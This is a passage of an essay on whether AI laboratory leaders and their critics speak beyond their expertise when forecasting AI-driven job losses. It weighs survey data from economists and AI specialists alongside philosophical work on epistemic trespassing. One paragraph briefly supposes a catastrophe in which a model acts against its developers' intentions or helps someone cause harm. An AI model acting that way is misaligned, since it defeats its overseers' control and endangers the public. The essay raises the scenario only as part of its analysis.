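Ballantyne accepts that an expert may disregard a field with no relevant evidence, such as astrology. A laboratory leader could argue that labour economics has no evidence about advanced AI. Looms and spreadsheets took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Amodei calls AI a "general labour substitute for humans" in a January essay quoted in Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). If AI can learn new jobs as quickly as people can, displaced workers may have no jobs to move to, and data on earlier machines would be a poor guide to its effects.

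But economists also study cases without precedent. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Anton Korinek of an economy with AI that can outperform most workers. Productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. This supports Amodei's worry, so he has no reason to dismiss economics. Showing that a precedent doesn't apply also requires knowing the precedent. Ballantyne warns that researchers are quick to dismiss work they don't do themselves. Many philosophers have told him that a central problem in his own specialism is a complete waste of time.

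The novelty of a situation is a better reason to speak up than to be certain. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from other fields, who should normally defer on medical questions such as vaccination, may have a duty to act differently in a new emergency. A physicist who sees something alarming in a laboratory may likewise have a duty to report it, but that duty isn't evidence for a forecast such as the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

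### The curve as proof

A leader might instead claim that their own evidence settles the matter. They could argue that AI's abilities have risen steadily for years, so AI will overtake office workers and cause mass unemployment. Ballantyne would ask why informed people still disagree if the evidence is so strong. The leader could reply that the others don't expect the trend to continue. Cunningham argued similarly in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics but disagree about whether such powerful AI will arrive.

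Karger and colleagues tested this by asking economists, AI specialists and others to forecast the American economy under different assumptions about AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual economic growth, first in general and then assuming this rapid scenario happens.

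| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

People still disagreed when they all assumed the same progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues calculated that disagreement about the long run came mainly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. So even if a leader convinced everyone that AI progress would continue on its current curve, most of the disagreement would remain. The economists expected unemployment of about 6 percent in the rapid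 scenario, while Amodei has suggested that AI could push it to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

The survey's researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the questionnaire, which took about eight hours. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of famous names the researchers had hoped to include.

### How far skills transfer

Ballantyne expects trespassers to rely most often on the claim that their skills carry over to the new field. Psychologists have studied such transfer for more than a century. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, schoolboys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. The experimenters explained to one group that water bends light and makes submerged objects appear out of place. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it than the others.

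That was near transfer, because the new task closely resembled the old one. Psychologists are more pessimistic about far transfer, where the settings are quite different. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper. People also apply skills to problems they don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked the captain's age, about three quarters gave a number. One boy added the two numbers to get 36 and said the problem was easy.

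A physicist who starts fitting loss curves can still use much of their training, because the measurements come from controlled experiments and the graphs look familiar. Extending a trend in employment is much further from physics, because nobody can run a hundred economies and vary one quantity at a time. The graph may look the same, but a physicist who extends a straight line out of habit is applying a procedure without checking whether it fits the problem.

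Expertise can also transfer partially. In another study that Ballantyne describes, specialists in American history interpreted documents about a Revolutionary War battle better than other historians, who still did better than high school students. Physicists may therefore have some advantage over the general public on economic questions without being as good as economists.

Ballantyne's test for whether expertise transfers is a track record in the new field. A classical pianist who claims to play jazz, for example, should play some. Amodei's record is good on some technical questions and mixed on how quickly programmers would hand their work to AI. It is almost empty on employment, the subject farthest from his expertise, because the deadlines for his predictions have not yet passed. His confidence can't substitute for a record, because people who know little about a subject tend to lack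 the knowledge to notice their mistakes. Even if his skills did transfer, he would still need to know the evidence in the new field.

### Which economists?

On 18 April 2026, LeCun advised people to listen to economists about jobs, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun’s Labor Market Warning* (2026). When someone pointed out that the remarks he was attacking came from an old interview, he replied that they were still wrong and dangerous. Two days later LeCun (2026) added that Hinton understood the subject even less than Amodei did. He recommended listening to Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

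The recommended experts disagree with one another. Aghion and a colleague estimated that AI would add between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Acemoglu's estimate was about 0.07 points. Brynjolfsson has published evidence that supports Amodei's view. He and two colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread.

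Other economists dispute what such declines mean. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was largely unrelated to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. Angelo reports that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2 percent in September 2025 to 6.4 percent the following March. That is evidence against a general collapse in entry-level work, though such a broad figure could hide a fall confined to a few occupations. According to an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most economists see little disruption so far, but they are beginning to take the possibility seriously and worry that policymakers are unprepared.

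LeCun is right that this research exists and that a laboratory leader should know it, but it does not support his own certainty. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called the idea that AI would eliminate 20 percent of jobs "ridiculously stupid". His main evidence was that new technologies have usually taken about 15 years to deliver their productivity gains.

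### What economists may not know

Laboratory leaders can fairly reply that economists also lack evidence, since they have not seen the models still in testing. In that case both groups are speaking outside their expertise, and it is unclear which one is the outsider, as Noah Smith would point out.

The survey lends this some support. Economists gave a 39 percent chance to a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. The survey closed in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than paying clients' projects, its margin of error is wide, and the scenario requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person. Even so, AI seems to have nearly reached one of the milestones for 2030 before the survey closed.

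However, the AI specialists gave the slow scenario almost the same probability, 38 percent. Working in or around the industry evidently did not make them much more optimistic than the economists on average. Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within the groups than between them. Therefore, not everyone who sees the technology up close comes to share Amodei's view.

### Knowing whom to defer to

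Amodei can read a labour market study and follow its statistics, so he may well have some of the skills he needs. By Levy and Varley's standard, he would also need to know whom to defer to. This sense, which they call the guardrails, comes from long experience in a field, and people who judge questions outside their own field almost always lack it.

For example, a newcomer to the research on young workers may think Brynjolfsson's study settles the matter. Somebody who knows the field will ask how the Danish data compare, whether wages fell too, and which other explanations the field has already considered. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that patterns of deference differ between fields and even between branches of one field, so outsiders cannot learn them from general rules.

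Levy is more pessimistic about everyone else. Philosophers have proposed that the public choose between experts by their credentials, track record, agreement with colleagues and freedom from bias, but he argues that people need expertise to apply these tests properly when experts disagree. Bias, for example, is hard to judge. LeCun distrusts chief executives because they have products to sell, but he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building a rival kind of AI to overcome what he sees as the weak reasoning of current models. A reader can see that both LeCun and the chief executives have an interest, but not whose judgment it distorts more.

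Levy thinks people mostly trust new claims because they already trust the institutions making them, and that reformers should make institutions more trustworthy. This seems right about unsettled disputes, but it is too pessimistic about forecasts that name a date. Anyone can check in 2030 whether half of entry-level office jobs have gone, even if people still disagree about the cause.

### Danger and laws

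A laboratory leader can defer to an established field on questions about jobs, but no single field covers the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would require a model that acts against its developers' intentions or helps someone who means harm, people who fail to stop it, and a means of causing enormous damage, such as a new pathogen. Physicists who build models can contribute most on questions about the model, while microbiologists, security specialists and political scientists know more about the rest.

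The argument from novelty is stronger here than it is for jobs because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. But that lack of data should make everyone less certain, including the people who build the models. It does not make a physicist's estimate of the probability better than a microbiologist's, though it does make it unreasonable to ignore either estimate.

Legislators may treat a witness as an expert on everything they ask about. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses in court must not testify outside their expertise, even if they say they are no longer speaking as experts, and that judges can often recognise when they do so from their credentials and track record. Levy would doubt that judges can. Credentials would certainly be a poor guide to physicists who changed fields. Kaplan's physics degree would wrongly disqualify him on scaling laws,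 where he has contributory expertise, while his job title might wrongly qualify him on unemployment insurance.

People also disagree about laws because they want different things. In the survey, 13.7 percent of economists supported a government job guarantee, against 57.1 percent of the public. Economists can estimate what such a programme would cost, and laboratories can estimate how soon it might be needed, but how much security a country owes its workers is not a technical question. Laboratory leaders can still make useful suggestions. In January, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's proposal that AI companies encourage their customers to do more with the same number of people, rather than the same amount with fewer. This is partly advice about his own business, where he has a track record.

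### Working with the other field

Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require experts to trespass on other fields, and suggests that we should "never trespass alone". If a colleague from the other field tests an answer and finds it sound, the trespasser has better reason to believe it. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning recommend that researchers in neighbouring fields work side by side more often.

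The history of science supports a generous attitude toward experts who venture outside their own field. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some important discoveries would have been impossible without such trespassers. Erwin Schrödinger, a physicist Ballantyne mentions, published a book on biology in 1944 and apologised in its preface for leaving his own subject. James Watson and Francis Crick, who later worked out the structure of DNA, both said the book had influenced them. It was useful because it gave biologists questions to investigate.

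AI laboratories have sometimes worked with economists. Tyna Eloundou and others at OpenAI worked with Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania's business school to estimate which tasks GPT-4 could speed up. The laboratory knew the model, and the economists could work out what its abilities implied for the whole economy. Aghion's estimate of productivity growth started from their figures. In 2025 Anthropic set up a council of outside economists. It also published a range of policies for different degrees of disruption, from training grants to sovereign wealth funds, and Karger and colleagues drew on this approach when they designed their survey.

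Amodei's best-known number, his forecast about entry-level jobs, has not had the same treatment. He gave it as his own judgment, apparently without publishing a model that an economist could test. Ballantyne also sees a problem with his own remedy, since trespassers may be unable to tell whether their collaborators represent the field. The problem is greater when a company chooses its own advisers, so collaborations whose data and methods outsiders can check deserve more weight.

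The survey may eventually provide the track record that Ballantyne asks for. According to Karger and colleagues, it will let people see whether economists or AI specialists made more accurate forecasts for 2030.
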